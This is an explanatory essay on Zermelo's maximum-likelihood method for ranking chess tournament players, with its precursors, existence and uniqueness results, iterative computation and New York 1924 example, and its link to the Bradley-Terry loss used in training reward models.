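# Zermelo's 1929 maximum-likelihood ranking of tournaments and the Bradley-Terry loss in reward learning

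## Scoring chess tournaments before Zermelo

The Bradley-Terry model is a formula for the probability that one of two competitors beats the other. Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician better known for his work on the foundations of set theory, devised it to rate chess players. His paper came out in 1928, in a journal volume completed in 1929, and the literature uses both dates. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same formula in 1952, apparently without knowing of Zermelo, and it was named after them. Developers of language models now ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, and use the formula to turn many such picks into a numerical measure of quality for training the model. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes it as the default choice for this purpose, and Nathan Lambert, in the *RLHF Book*,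 calls the version built on it canonical.

A *paired comparison* records which of two items won, or which one a judge preferred, but not by how much. A decisive chess game is a paired comparison, and so is a reader's choice between two answers.

The *likelihood* is the probability that a model with given parameter values assigns to the observed results. For example, if a coin's chance of heads is p, a particular sequence of ten tosses with seven heads has probability p⁷(1 − p)³. This is about 0.00098 for a fair coin, 0.0022 for p = 0.7 and 0.00048 for p = 0.9. It is highest at p = 0.7, which is therefore the *maximum-likelihood estimate*. The likelihood shrinks with every further toss, so statisticians usually take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The p that maximizes the likelihood also minimizes the negative of this logarithm. Machine-learning researchers call a quantity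 that training is meant to reduce a *loss*, and the negative log-likelihood is one of the most common.

The *logistic function*, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at 0, about 0.73 at 1 and about 0.88 at 2, and it approaches 0 for very negative numbers and 1 for very large ones without reaching either. If every item has a score, then σ of the difference between two scores can serve as the probability that the first item wins. Adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Zermelo wrote the probability that a player wins as that player's share of the two players' combined strength, which is equivalent if each score is the logarithm of a strength.

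A *reward model* is a function, nowadays usually a neural network, that assigns numbers to responses so that preferred responses get higher numbers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses get high rewards. The usual loss for one comparison, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) sets out, is −ln σ(reward of the preferred response minus reward of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores two points lower. This is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley-Terry model, so minimising it means looking for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, as Zermelo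 did with the results of chess games.

### Counting points

In the ordinary tournament Zermelo had in mind, every player meets every other the same number of times, usually twice so that each has the first move once. A win earns one point, a draw earns each side half a point, and the highest total takes first prize. David and Edwards (2001), in *The Evaluation of Tournament Outcomes*, their introduction to an English translation of Zermelo's paper, rightly call this the obvious method for such events. In a complete round robin everyone has faced the same field, so nobody gains points from having easier opponents. Zermelo, in *The calculation of the results of a tournament* (1928), accepted the order of finish this method produces. It treats all games alike, regardless of when they took place, and so leaves little to chance.

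Ranking players by total wins fails when they have played unequal numbers of games. Suppose a tournament breaks off when one player has won five games out of six and another six out of ten. The second player has more wins, but the first has won a higher percentage of games. Comparing percentages is fair only if the two had faced similarly strong opponents, and there is no reason to expect that in a half-finished tournament.

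Zermelo's second complaint applies even to complete tournaments. Point totals may put players in the right order and still be a bad measure of how much stronger one is than another. He imagined a master who plays one game against each of n weak players and wins them all, for n points. The weak players also play each other. That makes n(n − 1)/2 games and as many points to share out, or (n − 1)/2 points each on average. The master's total, divided by their average, is

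n ÷ (n − 1)/2 = 2n/(n − 1).

With three weak opponents, the master's score is three times their average. With ten it is 2.2 times, with a hundred it is 2.02 times, and the ratio approaches 2 as the number of opponents grows. His apparent superiority therefore shrinks as he beats more opponents, and Zermelo remarked drily that the method favours mediocrity. The ratio would also be the same for a world champion as for a decent club player who won every game.

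### Landau's relative scores

In the late nineteenth century, chess journals debated whether a player who did well against strong opponents but slipped against weak ones deserved a higher place than one who did the reverse, as Sinn and Ziegler (2022) recount in *Landau on Chess Tournaments and Google's PageRank*. The Austrian player Oscar Gelbfuhs proposed an early remedy in 1873. He counted the points as usual, then gave each player a second score equal to the sum of the first scores of everyone that player beat, plus half the first scores of everyone that player drew with. A win over a strong opponent therefore counted for more than a win over a weak one.

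Applying the same recipe to the second scores gives a third set, and so on. The number theorist Edmund Landau, then eighteen, saw that the ranking therefore depends on where one stops. Vigna (2009) discusses this point in *Spectral Ranking*, a history of such methods. The statistician Maurice Kendall published an example in 1955 that shows this dependence. Each of six players plays every other player once, without draws, and Kendall's version of the recipe also credits each player with half of his own previous score.

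| Player | Beat | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 14.25 | 34.125 |
| 2 | 4, 5 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 13.125 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 4.5 | 11.25 | 26.625 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.25 | 16.875 |
| 5 | 4, 6 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 13.125 |
| 6 | 2, 4 | 2.5 | 5.25 | 13.125 |

Player 4 won only one game, but it was against player 1. He is last on the first score, tied with three others on the second, and alone in third place on the third. He stays third on every later score.

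Landau's proposal, in his first publication (1895), was to look directly for scores that another round of the recipe would leave unchanged, apart from multiplying all of them by a common factor. Write a_ij for the points that player i took from player j, and x_i for the unknown quality of player i. Landau required, for every player,

λ · x_i = a_i1 · x_1 + a_i2 · x_2 + … + a_in · x_n.

A player's quality is thus proportional to the summed quality of the players he beat, with draws counting half. A list of numbers that satisfies these equations is an *eigenvector* of the table of results, and the common factor λ is its *eigenvalue*. The definition is circular, because each player's quality depends on the others', but this is not a problem as long as the equations have a sensible solution. Landau did not consider in 1895 whether they had one, or which λ to use. He returned to both questions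 in 1914, using a new theorem now named after Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius. According to the theorem, a table without negative entries has a largest real eigenvalue, and the corresponding qualities are never negative. They are also unique, up to a common factor, provided every group of players won or drew at least one game against the rest.

Having put his method on a sound footing, Landau explained why he would not recommend it. Consider three players, the first of whom beats both of the others. If players 2 and 3 draw, the equations are

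λx₁ = x₂ + x₃,  λx₂ = ½x₃,  λx₃ = ½x₂,

and the solution is λ = ½ with qualities 4, 1 and 1. If the organisers divide the prize money in proportion to quality, player 2 receives a sixth of it. Now let player 2 win that game instead:

λx₁ = x₂ + x₃,  λx₂ = x₃,  λx₃ = 0.

If λ were nonzero, the last equation would make x₃ zero, the middle one would then make x₂ zero, and the first would make x₁ zero. So λ is zero, which forces x₂ and x₃ to be zero and leaves qualities of 1, 0 and 0. Player 2 earns nothing for beating an opponent whose quality is zero, and would have done better with a draw.

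The zeros in the table are only part of the problem. Player 1 is unbeaten in both tournaments, so the condition for a unique solution fails, as Landau knew. According to Sinn and Ziegler, he changed player 1's win over player 3 from 1–0 to (1 − ε)–ε, for some tiny ε, and then let ε shrink. This does little for player 2. With ε = 0.001 he finishes above player 3, but his share of the prize is about 8.5 per cent, half of what the draw would have brought him. A score that can fall because a player won is also unsatisfactory as a measure of strength, which is what Zermelo wanted. Vigna notes that Landau's 1914 paper also contains an example, from his correspondence with Perron, in which slight changes to the table lead to paradoxical results. Zermelo cited that paper and granted that proposals of this type were mathematically interesting, but gave their occasional paradoxes as a reason to try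 something else.

The paradoxes may be rare in practice. When the mathematician Dirk Frettlöh recomputed eleven seasons of the German football league by Landau's method, the champion changed in only one. Wei and Kendall rediscovered Landau's idea in the 1950s, and it is a central part of PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages.

Landau's equations contain no probabilities, however, so qualities of 4 and 1 cannot be used to predict how often the first player will beat the second. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* mentions a 1929 letter to Zermelo from Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world chess champion, which said that Zermelo's paper was the first to apply probability theory to measuring chess strength. Lasker seems to have been right, at least for chess.

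### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis L. Thurstone, of the University of Chicago, published a similar idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927, two years before Zermelo's paper. He studied how observers judge which of two cylinders is heavier, which of two greys is darker, or which of two handwriting specimens is better. An observer asked about the same pair on different occasions does not always give the same answer. Thurstone concluded that the impression an item makes fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer names whichever item makes the larger impression at that moment.

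Thurstone took the impressions of each item to follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let S₁ and S₂ be the typical values for two items, d₁ and d₂ the spreads (standard deviations) of their impressions, and r the correlation between the two. The difference between two normally distributed impressions is itself normally distributed, and the first item wins whenever that difference is positive. The law follows:

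S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁d₂),

where x₁₂ is the point on the standard bell curve that has below it the observed proportion of judgments in favour of item 1.

Thurstone pointed out that the law in this general form can't be used to build a scale. If every pair has its own correlation, each new observation adds an unknown, and there are always more unknowns than equations. He therefore listed five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. Assuming a single correlation for the whole series makes the problem solvable with five or more items, since five items give ten equations in nine unknowns. The simplest version, Case V, assumes equal spreads and no correlation, which gives S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 · x₁₂, where 1.4142 is the square root of 2. If an observer prefers one specimen to another in 76 per cent of trials, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the two specimens lie one unit apart. Case V can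 also convert a difference in scores into a probability, as the logistic function does, but with a different curve.

Thurstone acknowledged that the normal distribution was his choice. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing of items that makes a single observer's impressions of any one of them normally distributed. The definition can fail, because a spacing that works for one item must also work for its neighbours, and he thought experimenters should check that it does. When the impressions come from a group of people, the normal distribution is an assumption, which he considered safe unless prejudices about some feature of the items divide the judges into camps.

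Thurstone's law of comparative judgment started from the laws of Weber and Fechner, which relate the strength of a sensation to its physical stimulus, rather than from the chess problem. He wanted a scale for qualities that have no physical unit, such as good handwriting. In *The Measurement of Value* he later called this independence from physical measurement perhaps the law's principal characteristic. Zermelo is unlikely to have borrowed from him, because a first draft of Zermelo's paper, under a different title, dates from 1919.

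The normal and logistic versions usually give very similar results when fitted to the same data, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. With suitable stretching, the two curves always differ by less than one percentage point. Statisticians later found that impressions with another distribution lead to the logistic curve exactly. A larger obstacle to applying Thurstone's procedure to a chess table was his assumption that the observer judges each pair often enough to yield a meaningful proportion. Two masters meet only once or twice in a tournament, and if one of them wins both games, the proportion is 1, for which x₁₂ is infinite.

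## Zermelo's model and when it has a solution

Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, looked for the playing strengths that make the results of a tournament most probable. Glickman notes that Zermelo called his 1919 draft "A new method for calculating a tournament". Zermelo dated the finished paper 1928 in his own bibliographies.

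### The model and the likelihood

Each player i has a positive number u_i, his strength. Zermelo assumed that the chances of two players who meet are in proportion to their strengths:

P(i beats j) = u_i / (u_i + u_j).

A player of strength 3 therefore beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. Zermelo gave no reason for preferring this formula to others. Glickman finds this interesting because Thurstone had just based his own model on the normal curve.

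Zermelo also assumed that every game has a winner and that games are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of all the results together is then the product of the probabilities of the single games. Each game that i won contributes a factor u_i to the numerator, and each game between i and j contributes a factor u_i + u_j to the denominator. Let g_i be the total number of games that player i won, and k_ij the number of games between i and j. The likelihood is

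L = (u₁^g₁ · u₂^g₂ · … · uₙ^gₙ) ÷ (the product of (u_i + u_j)^k_ij over all pairs).

If the record gives only the score of each match, the likelihood has a further factor, the number of orders in which the wins could have come. Zermelo credited a Professor Ostrowski with pointing this out. The factor does not depend on the strengths, so it does not change which strengths maximize the likelihood.

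In a footnote, Zermelo compared his approach to a method common in the theory of gases, where physicists look for the most probable state of a very large number of molecules. Glickman thinks Zermelo's background in statistical mechanics may have guided him to maximum likelihood. The statistician R. A. Fisher had developed maximum likelihood in a series of papers beginning in 1912, but it is unclear whether Zermelo knew them.

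Chess players often draw, and Zermelo handled draws by pretending that twice as many games had taken place. Each real win counts as two wins, and each draw as one win for either side, which agrees with the usual half point. Glickman warns that anyone who takes the doubled number of games at face value will think the estimated strengths more precise than they are. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, accept the half-point rule when the aim is only to estimate strengths. It says nothing about how often players draw. For that they use a formula that the statistician Roger Davidson published in 1970, in which a win for i, a win for j and a draw have chances in the proportion

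u_i : u_j : ν√(u_i · u_j),

where ν measures how common draws are in general. Draws are then most likely between equals, and the chances in a decisive game are the same as Zermelo's.

### Expected wins and actual wins

The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum of g_i · ln u_i over all players, minus the sum of k_ij · ln(u_i + u_j) over all pairs. If it has a maximum at which every strength is positive, its derivative with respect to each u_i must be zero there:

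g_i / u_i − Σ_j k_ij / (u_i + u_j) = 0.

Multiplying by u_i gives the equation that Zermelo numbered (8):

Σ_j k_ij · u_i / (u_i + u_j) = g_i.

Each term on the left is a number of games multiplied by the probability that player i wins one of them, so the left side is his expected number of wins. The equation sets this equal to his actual number of wins.

For example, suppose A beats B by two games to one, B beats C by two games to one, and A and C never meet. B has the most wins with three, followed by A with two and C with one. But the strengths of A, B and C that maximize the likelihood are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1, so A ranks first.

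| Player | Opponents | Expected wins at 4 : 2 : 1 | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, three games | 3 · 4/6 = 2 | 2 |
| B | A and C, three games each | 3 · 2/6 + 3 · 2/3 = 3 | 3 |
| C | B, three games | 3 · 1/3 = 1 | 1 |

With these strengths, the six results have probability (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)² = 16/729, or about 0.022. The probability would be about 0.016 with equal strengths and 0.0135 with strengths proportional to the win totals, 2 : 3 : 1. The fitted strengths also give A a 4/5 chance of beating C, whom he has never played.

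Ranking the three players by percentage of games won (67, 50 and 33) would have given the same order. Suppose, however, that a fourth player, D, plays four games against C and wins three. His 75 per cent is the highest, but all his games were against the weakest player. Equation (8) gives D a strength of 3 and leaves the others at 4, 2 and 1, so he ranks below A. Accounting for opponents' strength in this way answers Zermelo's complaint about tournaments that break off early.

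Multiplying all strengths by the same number leaves every win probability u_i / (u_i + u_j) unchanged. Strengths of 400, 200 and 100 describe A, B and C just as well as 4, 2 and 1. Summing equation (8) over all players shows only that the expected wins add up to the number of games, which is true for any strengths. For n players there are therefore only n − 1 independent equations, as many as there are ratios to find. Zermelo fixed the scale by making the strengths add up to 1, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 in the example. Statisticians who work with scores usually make the scores add up to 0 instead, which gives strengths of 2, 1 and ½.

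### Complete round robins

B's three wins put him first on points but second in strength because he played twice as many games as the others. Zermelo showed that such a reversal cannot happen when every player meets every other the same number of times. If i is weaker than j, he has a smaller chance than j of beating any third player, and a smaller chance of beating j than j has of beating him. He therefore has fewer expected wins and, by equation (8), fewer actual wins. In such a tournament, the fitted strengths rank the players in the same order as their points but, with more than two players, spread them further apart than the points do.

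The likelihood depends on the results only through the players' totals g_i, so for a given schedule it does not matter which opponents a player beat. In Zermelo's smallest interesting example, three players each play the others once and finish with ½, 1 and 1½ points. Two quite different sets of results give these totals.

| Player | First possibility | Second possibility | Points | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
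| 1 | drew with 2, lost to 3 | lost to 2, drew with 3 | ½ | 0.130 |
| 2 | drew with 1, drew with 3 | beat 1, lost to 3 | 1 | 0.278 |
| 3 | beat 1, drew with 2 | drew with 1, beat 2 | 1½ | 0.592 |

Player 3 has three times as many points as player 1 and about four and a half times his strength. In the second case player 1 took his half point from the strongest player rather than the middle one, but this doesn't raise his estimated strength.

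Gelbfuhs's recipe was designed to give such credit, which is why player 4 came third in Kendall's six-player example. Zermelo's method gives strengths of about 5.9 to players 1 and 3, 1 to players 2, 5 and 6, and 0.41 to player 4, who comes last. Under the model, his win over player 1 was unlikely. But he lost to the four others, three of whom were much weaker than player 1, and those losses count against him more heavily than losses to strong players would. In a complete round robin the two effects balance exactly. Strength of opposition matters in Zermelo's model when players have had different schedules, and Gelbfuhs's aim seems better founded in that case.

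### Players who lose every game

Equation (8) assumes that the likelihood has a maximum with positive strengths, but it may not have one. Suppose A beats B 2–1 as before, but B now beats C 3–0. C's strength appears in the likelihood only in the factor (u_B / (u_B + u_C))³, the probability that B wins all three games. Making C weaker always increases this factor.

| C's strength as a fraction of B's | Probability that B wins all three | Likelihood, with A twice as strong as B |
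|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.296 | 0.044 |
| 1/10 | 0.751 | 0.111 |
| 1/100 | 0.971 | 0.144 |
| 1/1000 | 0.997 | 0.148 |

The likelihood approaches 4/27, about 0.1481, without reaching it for any positive strength of C. In terms of scores, C's score falls without limit.

Zermelo dealt with this by studying the least upper bound of the likelihood, which always exists because a probability cannot exceed 1. The bound is greater than zero, since equal strengths give every game a probability of 1/2 and N games a likelihood of (1/2)^N. Now suppose that one player's strength shrinks to zero as the likelihood approaches its bound, while the other strengths stay positive. That player must have lost every game, because the probability of any win would shrink to zero and take the whole likelihood to zero, below its bound. Conversely, if a player has lost every game, his strength appears only in the denominator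 of the likelihood, so reducing it always raises the likelihood.

Zermelo therefore gave a player a strength of zero if he was the only one to lose all his games. He added in a footnote that this only seems paradoxical, since a player could not have done worse however weak he was. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but a strength of zero is harder to accept as a forecast, because it implies from three defeats that C will never beat A or B.

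### Existence and uniqueness

The same argument applies to a group of players. If the strengths of everyone in the group shrink to zero while those of the others do not, no member of the group can have beaten anyone outside it. A tournament with such a group is *reducible*. A tournament is *irreducible* if, for every way of dividing the players into two groups, each group has won at least one game against the other. The first example, with A, B and C, is irreducible because both players won at least one game in each of the two matches, and A and C need not have played each other.

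Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from each player to everyone he has beaten, the tournament is *irreducible* when we can follow the arrows from any player to any other. Mathematicians call such a network strongly connected. In the example, the arrows run from A through B to C and back to A.

In an irreducible tournament, the likelihood always has a maximum. If some strengths shrank to zero and others did not, at least one player in the first group would still have beaten a player in the second, and the probability of that win would shrink to zero. The likelihood would then fall below (1/2)^N. Strengths that bring the likelihood close to its upper bound must therefore stay away from zero, so the likelihood reaches that bound for some set of positive strengths, which satisfy equation (8).

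Zermelo's proof that there is only one such set is short. Suppose two different sets of strengths both satisfied equation (8), and scale each of them to add up to 1. Some players must have a higher strength in the second set than in the first; call them the risers. The other players have the same strength as before or a lower one. Now add up equation (8) over the risers alone. In a game between two risers, their chances of winning add up to 1 and exactly one of them won, so these games contribute equally to both sides and cancel. What remains is

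expected wins of the risers over the others = actual wins of the risers over the others.

The right side is the same for both sets of strengths. But every riser is stronger relative to every non-riser in the second set than in the first, so he has a better chance of winning each game between them. An irreducible tournament must include such games, so the expected number of wins on the left side must be larger for the second set, which is a contradiction.

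Changing the strengths in the example from 4 : 2 : 1 to 3 : 2 : 1 illustrates the argument. When each set of strengths is scaled to add up to 1, B's rises from 0.286 to 0.333 and C's from 0.143 to 0.167, while A's falls. B and C together won one game against A. Their expected number of wins against A matches this at 4 : 2 : 1, where it is 3 · 2/6 = 1, but at 3 : 2 : 1 it is 3 · 2/5 = 1.2.

The maximum satisfies equation (8), and only one set of ratios does, so any positive strengths that satisfy the equation maximize the likelihood. Zermelo also devised a step-by-step procedure for finding them. Irreducibility, a condition Lester Ford rediscovered in 1957, is necessary as well as sufficient. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) confirms that the condition is the same whether one fixes the sum of the strengths or the sum of the scores to set the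 scale.

*Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025) calls this condition stringent, and small tournaments often violate it. Zermelo found that if four players each play one another once without draws, the only irreducible result is the one in which two players win one game each and the other two win two games each. Only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes have these totals, and they give strengths of 1 : 1 : 3 : 3. With six players of equal strength, about 68 per cent of such tournaments are irreducible, and the proportion rises with more players. An unbeaten winner or a winless loser is more likely when the players are unequal.

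### Why a win always helps

Landau insisted that winning a game should never harm a player, but he found that his own method failed this requirement. Zermelo proved that the maximum-likelihood method meets it when the tournament is irreducible.

Zermelo compared two tournaments with the same schedule but different results, each with strengths that add up to 1. The argument about the risers applies again, except that the actual wins may now differ. The risers' expected wins over the other players have increased, and the number of games among the risers has not changed, so their total number of wins must be higher in the second tournament. If only one player, q, has more wins than before, q must therefore be one of the risers, so q's strength has gone up.

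If C wins two of his three games against B instead of one, for example, all three players finish with two wins.

| Player | Wins before | Strength before | Wins after | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.571 | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 0.286 | 2 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.143 | 2 | 0.4 |

C's strength nearly triples, overtaking B's and equaling A's. A is still twice as strong as B, but C's rise reduces A's share of the total, even though none of A's own games changed.

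In his proof, Zermelo keeps the number of games fixed and changes a loss into a win. The same reasoning shows that winning an additional game against any opponent raises a player's rating, by an amount that depends on the opponent. A strong player therefore does not lower his rating by beating a weak one.

### Prime tournaments

A reducible tournament can be split into smaller ones. Suppose the players divide into a lower and an upper group that played each other, but nobody in the lower group beat anybody in the upper one. The likelihood is then a product of three parts: the games within the lower group, the games within the upper group, and the games between them. Multiplying all strengths in the lower group by the same factor below 1 leaves the first two parts unchanged, since they depend only on ratios of strengths within a group, and brings the third part closer to 1. The way to raise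 the likelihood as far as possible is therefore to fit each group from its own games and scale the lower group's strengths toward zero.

The games between the groups then don't affect the strengths within either group. A is twice as strong as B whether B beats C 3–0 or 30–0.

Each group may itself be reducible, so one can keep dividing until no group can be split further. Zermelo called the remaining groups *prime tournaments*. A prime tournament may be a single player, such as an unbeaten champion. Zermelo showed that the prime tournaments are the same whichever division one makes first. A division never separates players of the same prime tournament, because it would also divide that tournament into a lower and an upper part, which is impossible by definition. In terms of the arrows, two players are in the same prime tournament if one can follow arrows from each to the other.

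Win totals give a quick test for divisions between prime tournaments in a complete round robin. If each pair plays k games, the p players with the fewest wins play k · p(p − 1)/2 games among themselves, so their combined wins must be at least that number. If their combined wins equal that number, they won no games against the rest, and a division lies just above them. For example, suppose three players play two games per pair and finish with 1, 1 and 4 wins. The lowest two have two wins in total and played two games against each other, so the third player stands alone at the top.

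One prime tournament ranks below another if one of its members lost to a member of the other, or if a chain of such defeats leads from it to the other. A chain can never lead back to its starting point, because the groups along it would then form a single prime tournament. Some pairs of groups may have no chain between them in either direction, and Zermelo called these *incomparable*. His example was two groups that never played each other but both beat a third, or both lost to it. The prime tournaments are therefore only partially ordered, a term he took from the mathematician Felix Hausdorff.

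Zermelo's general theorem covers any tournament. The likelihood approaches its least upper bound when two things happen:

1. Within each prime tournament, the strengths have the ratios that make the results of its own games most probable.
2. Whenever one prime tournament ranks below another, the strength of each player in the lower one, divided by that of each player in the higher one, shrinks to zero.

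The proof multiplies all the strengths in each prime tournament by that tournament's own factor, which leaves the probabilities of games within it unchanged. As the factor of a lower prime tournament shrinks relative to that of a higher one, the probability of the results between them approaches 1. All these probabilities can approach 1 together because the order of the prime tournaments has no cycles.

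To illustrate the possible cases, the next example again leaves out D and adds two players, E and F, to A, B and C. E beats F 2–1. The relation between the two groups depends on which other games were played.

| Additional results | Relation between {A, B, C} and {E, F} | Chance that A beats E |
|---|---|---|
| C beats E 1–0 | {E, F} ranks below {A, B, C} | 1 |
| C and E win one game each | all five form one irreducible tournament, with strengths 4 : 2 : 1 : 1 : ½ | 4/5 |
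| B and E each beat a new player, G, 1–0 | incomparable | anything from 0 to 1 |

In the first row, the method gives A a 100 per cent chance of beating E, although they have never met and only one game connects the two groups. A second game between C and E, with the opposite result, lowers the chance to 80 per cent, so the method's prediction is more extreme when there is less evidence. In the third row, G's strength is zero relative to everyone else's, and any ratio between the strengths of A and E fits the results equally well.

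Glickman describes the theorem more narrowly than Zermelo stated it. In Glickman's account, it applies only if the prime tournaments form an ordered sequence in which each has lost to the next, and he excludes incomparable groups. Zermelo's printed theorem includes tournaments with incomparable groups and leaves the ratio of strengths between those groups open. Zermelo claimed a unique solution only when no groups are incomparable.

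### Ranking everyone in a reducible tournament

Butler and Whelan restated the general case in modern terms and gave a way to compute it. Their program first records every direct win and then fills in all the chains of wins. If chains lead both ways between two players, the estimated probability that one beats the other lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain leads only one way, the probability is 1 for the player at its start. If there is no chain, the data do not determine the probability. The program then drops the games whose results have an estimated probability of 1 and estimates strengths from the rest. Without these steps, a program using equation (8) will converge slowly or not at all when some strengths are approaching zero.

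Organisers who have to rank every player need more than a partial order. They also cannot rely on the proof that a win always helps, because it assumes irreducibility. In the tournament that led Landau to reject his own method, as told by Sinn and Ziegler, player 1 beats both others, and player 2 either draws with player 3 or beats him. Under Zermelo's method, a draw leaves players 2 and 3 level, and a win puts player 2 infinitely far ahead of player 3. The win improves player 2's position, but his normalised strength is zero in both cases, so he gets no prize money either way if strengths decide it.

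Conner and Grant (2000), in *An extension of Zermelo's model for ranking by paired comparisons*, proposed changing the table of results slightly and studying what happens as the change shrinks. Their extension ranks the players for any table with no negative entries and keeps several of the desirable properties of Zermelo's model. One simple change of this kind credits every player with a small fraction ε of a win against every other player, which makes the tournament irreducible.

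With ε = 0.01, player 2 in Landau's example has a normalised strength of about 1.0 per cent after a draw and 1.9 per cent after a win. Both shares are small and vanish with ε, but the win nearly doubles his share, whereas under Landau's own correction the win halved it. The added fractions are a bigger problem for incomparable groups, because the real games are compatible with any ratio of strengths between such groups, so the added fractions determine which group ranks higher.

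*Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) improves on Conner and Grant's method and extends it to ties and home advantage. Including home advantage adds another way for the estimates to become infinite. If one group of teams hosted and won all its games against the other group, the likelihood is highest when the home advantage is infinite.

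Glickman recommends starting instead from a *prior distribution*, an assumption about how strengths vary among players before any games take place, which the results then revise. A player who has lost all three of his games receives a low strength but not zero, and further defeats lower it gradually. The estimates for him, and for groups that never met, depend partly on the prior, much as Conner and Grant's ranking depends on the disturbance. For predicting games, this is still an improvement on Zermelo's zeros, because three defeats are too little evidence that a player will always lose.

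## How Zermelo computed the strengths

Equation (8), which sets every player's expected wins equal to his actual wins, contains all the strengths at once. Zermelo solved it by algebra where he could. For the three players who finish with ½, 1 and 1½ points, it reduces to

3y³ + y² + y = 1,

where y is the middle player's strength as a fraction of the strongest player's. The only positive solution is y = 0.469. Four players who meet twice each can already produce seven irreducible sets of win totals, and most of these lead to equations of third or higher degree. For larger tournaments Zermelo turned to successive approximation.

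### The iteration

Dividing equation (8) by u_i and rearranging gives a rule for improving a guess:

new u_i = g_i ÷ [Σ_j k_ij / (u_i + u_j)],

where the strengths on the right are the current guesses. If we multiply the top and bottom by the old u_i, the rule becomes easier to read:

new u_i = old u_i × (actual wins of i) / (expected wins of i).

A player who won more games than the current guess predicts moves up in proportion, and one who won fewer moves down. When nobody moves, equation (8) holds. (Gradient methods use the same comparison: the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a player's score is his actual wins minus his expected wins.)

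If A, B and C were equally strong, their expected wins in the tournament would be 1.5, 3 and 1.5, but they actually won 2, 3 and 1. The first round of the calculation therefore multiplies A's strength by 4/3, leaves B's unchanged and multiplies C's by 2/3, which gives the ratio 2 : 1.5 : 1. At these strengths, A's expected wins are 1.71 and C's are 1.2, so the second round raises A's strength and lowers C's again.

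| Round | Ratio A : B : C | Strengths of A, B, C divided by 4, 2, 1 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.250, 0.500, 1.000 | 0.0156 |
| 1 | 2 : 1.5 : 1 | 0.333, 0.500, 0.667 | 0.0202 |
| 2 | 2.8 : 1.75 : 1 | 0.389, 0.486, 0.556 | 0.0214 |
| 3 | 3.31 : 1.87 : 1 | 0.421, 0.476, 0.509 | 0.0218 |
| 10 | 3.99 : 2.00 : 1 | 0.462, 0.463, 0.463 | 0.0219 |

Each later round removes roughly four ninths of the remaining error, so another correct decimal place costs about four rounds.

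One must first check that the tournament is irreducible and, if it is not, split it into prime tournaments. Zermelo recommended starting with all strengths equal to 1, using printed tables of reciprocals for the sums, and stopping when two successive rounds no longer differ noticeably.

### Why it converges

Zermelo's proof uses the quantities in the third column of the table. Let u be a solution of equation (8) and x the current guess. Zermelo divides each player's guessed strength by that player's true strength. If all the quotients are equal, the guess has the right ratios. Otherwise, let λ be the smallest quotient and μ the largest. It is then enough to show that the gap between them shrinks to zero.

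Under this rule, doubling all the guesses doubles all the results, and raising one guess never lowers any result, because it makes the denominators u_i + u_j larger and their reciprocals smaller. The rule leaves the strengths λu unchanged, since they solve equation (8). Every guess in x is at least as large as the corresponding strength in λu, so every result is also at least that large. By the same reasoning, no result exceeds the corresponding strength in μu. The interval from λ to μ therefore never widens.

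If everyone has played everyone else, each new strength depends on every old one. The largest quotient keeps every result above the lower limit by at least a fixed fraction κ of the gap, and the smallest keeps every result below the upper limit by at least the same amount. After one round the gap is at most 1 − 2κ times its previous size, so it shrinks at least geometrically.

If some pairs have not met, a round may leave the gap unchanged. Suppose A and C have each played B but not each other. A's new strength depends on B's old one but not on C's, so C's strength affects A's only in the following round, through B. With n players, every strength has affected every other after at most n − 1 rounds, so the argument applies to blocks of n − 1 rounds.

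The proof also gives a second argument that the solution is unique. If the rule starts from any solution, it leaves that solution unchanged. But the rule must also carry it to a multiple of u, so the solution was already a multiple of u. The proof does not guarantee fast convergence, because κ may be tiny.

### New York 1924

Zermelo's one large example was the New York masters' tournament of 1924, in which each of the eleven players played every other player twice. He scaled the strengths to add up to 100. The last column below uses these strengths to calculate Lasker's expected points per game. This is not quite the same as his chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win.

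| Place | Points out of 20 | Strength | Lasker's expected points per game against him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Lasker) | 16 | 26.4 | – |
| 2 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 12 | 10.7 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 11 | 8.71 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 7.84 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.12 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 9.5 | 6.40 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 8 | 4.72 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 7 | 3.84 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.44 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 5 | 2.43 | 0.92 |

Zermelo also printed the figures for his win-total test of irreducibility. The smallest difference between a lower group's total points and the points from games within the group is 4. It occurs for the ten players below Lasker, who took those 4 points from him.

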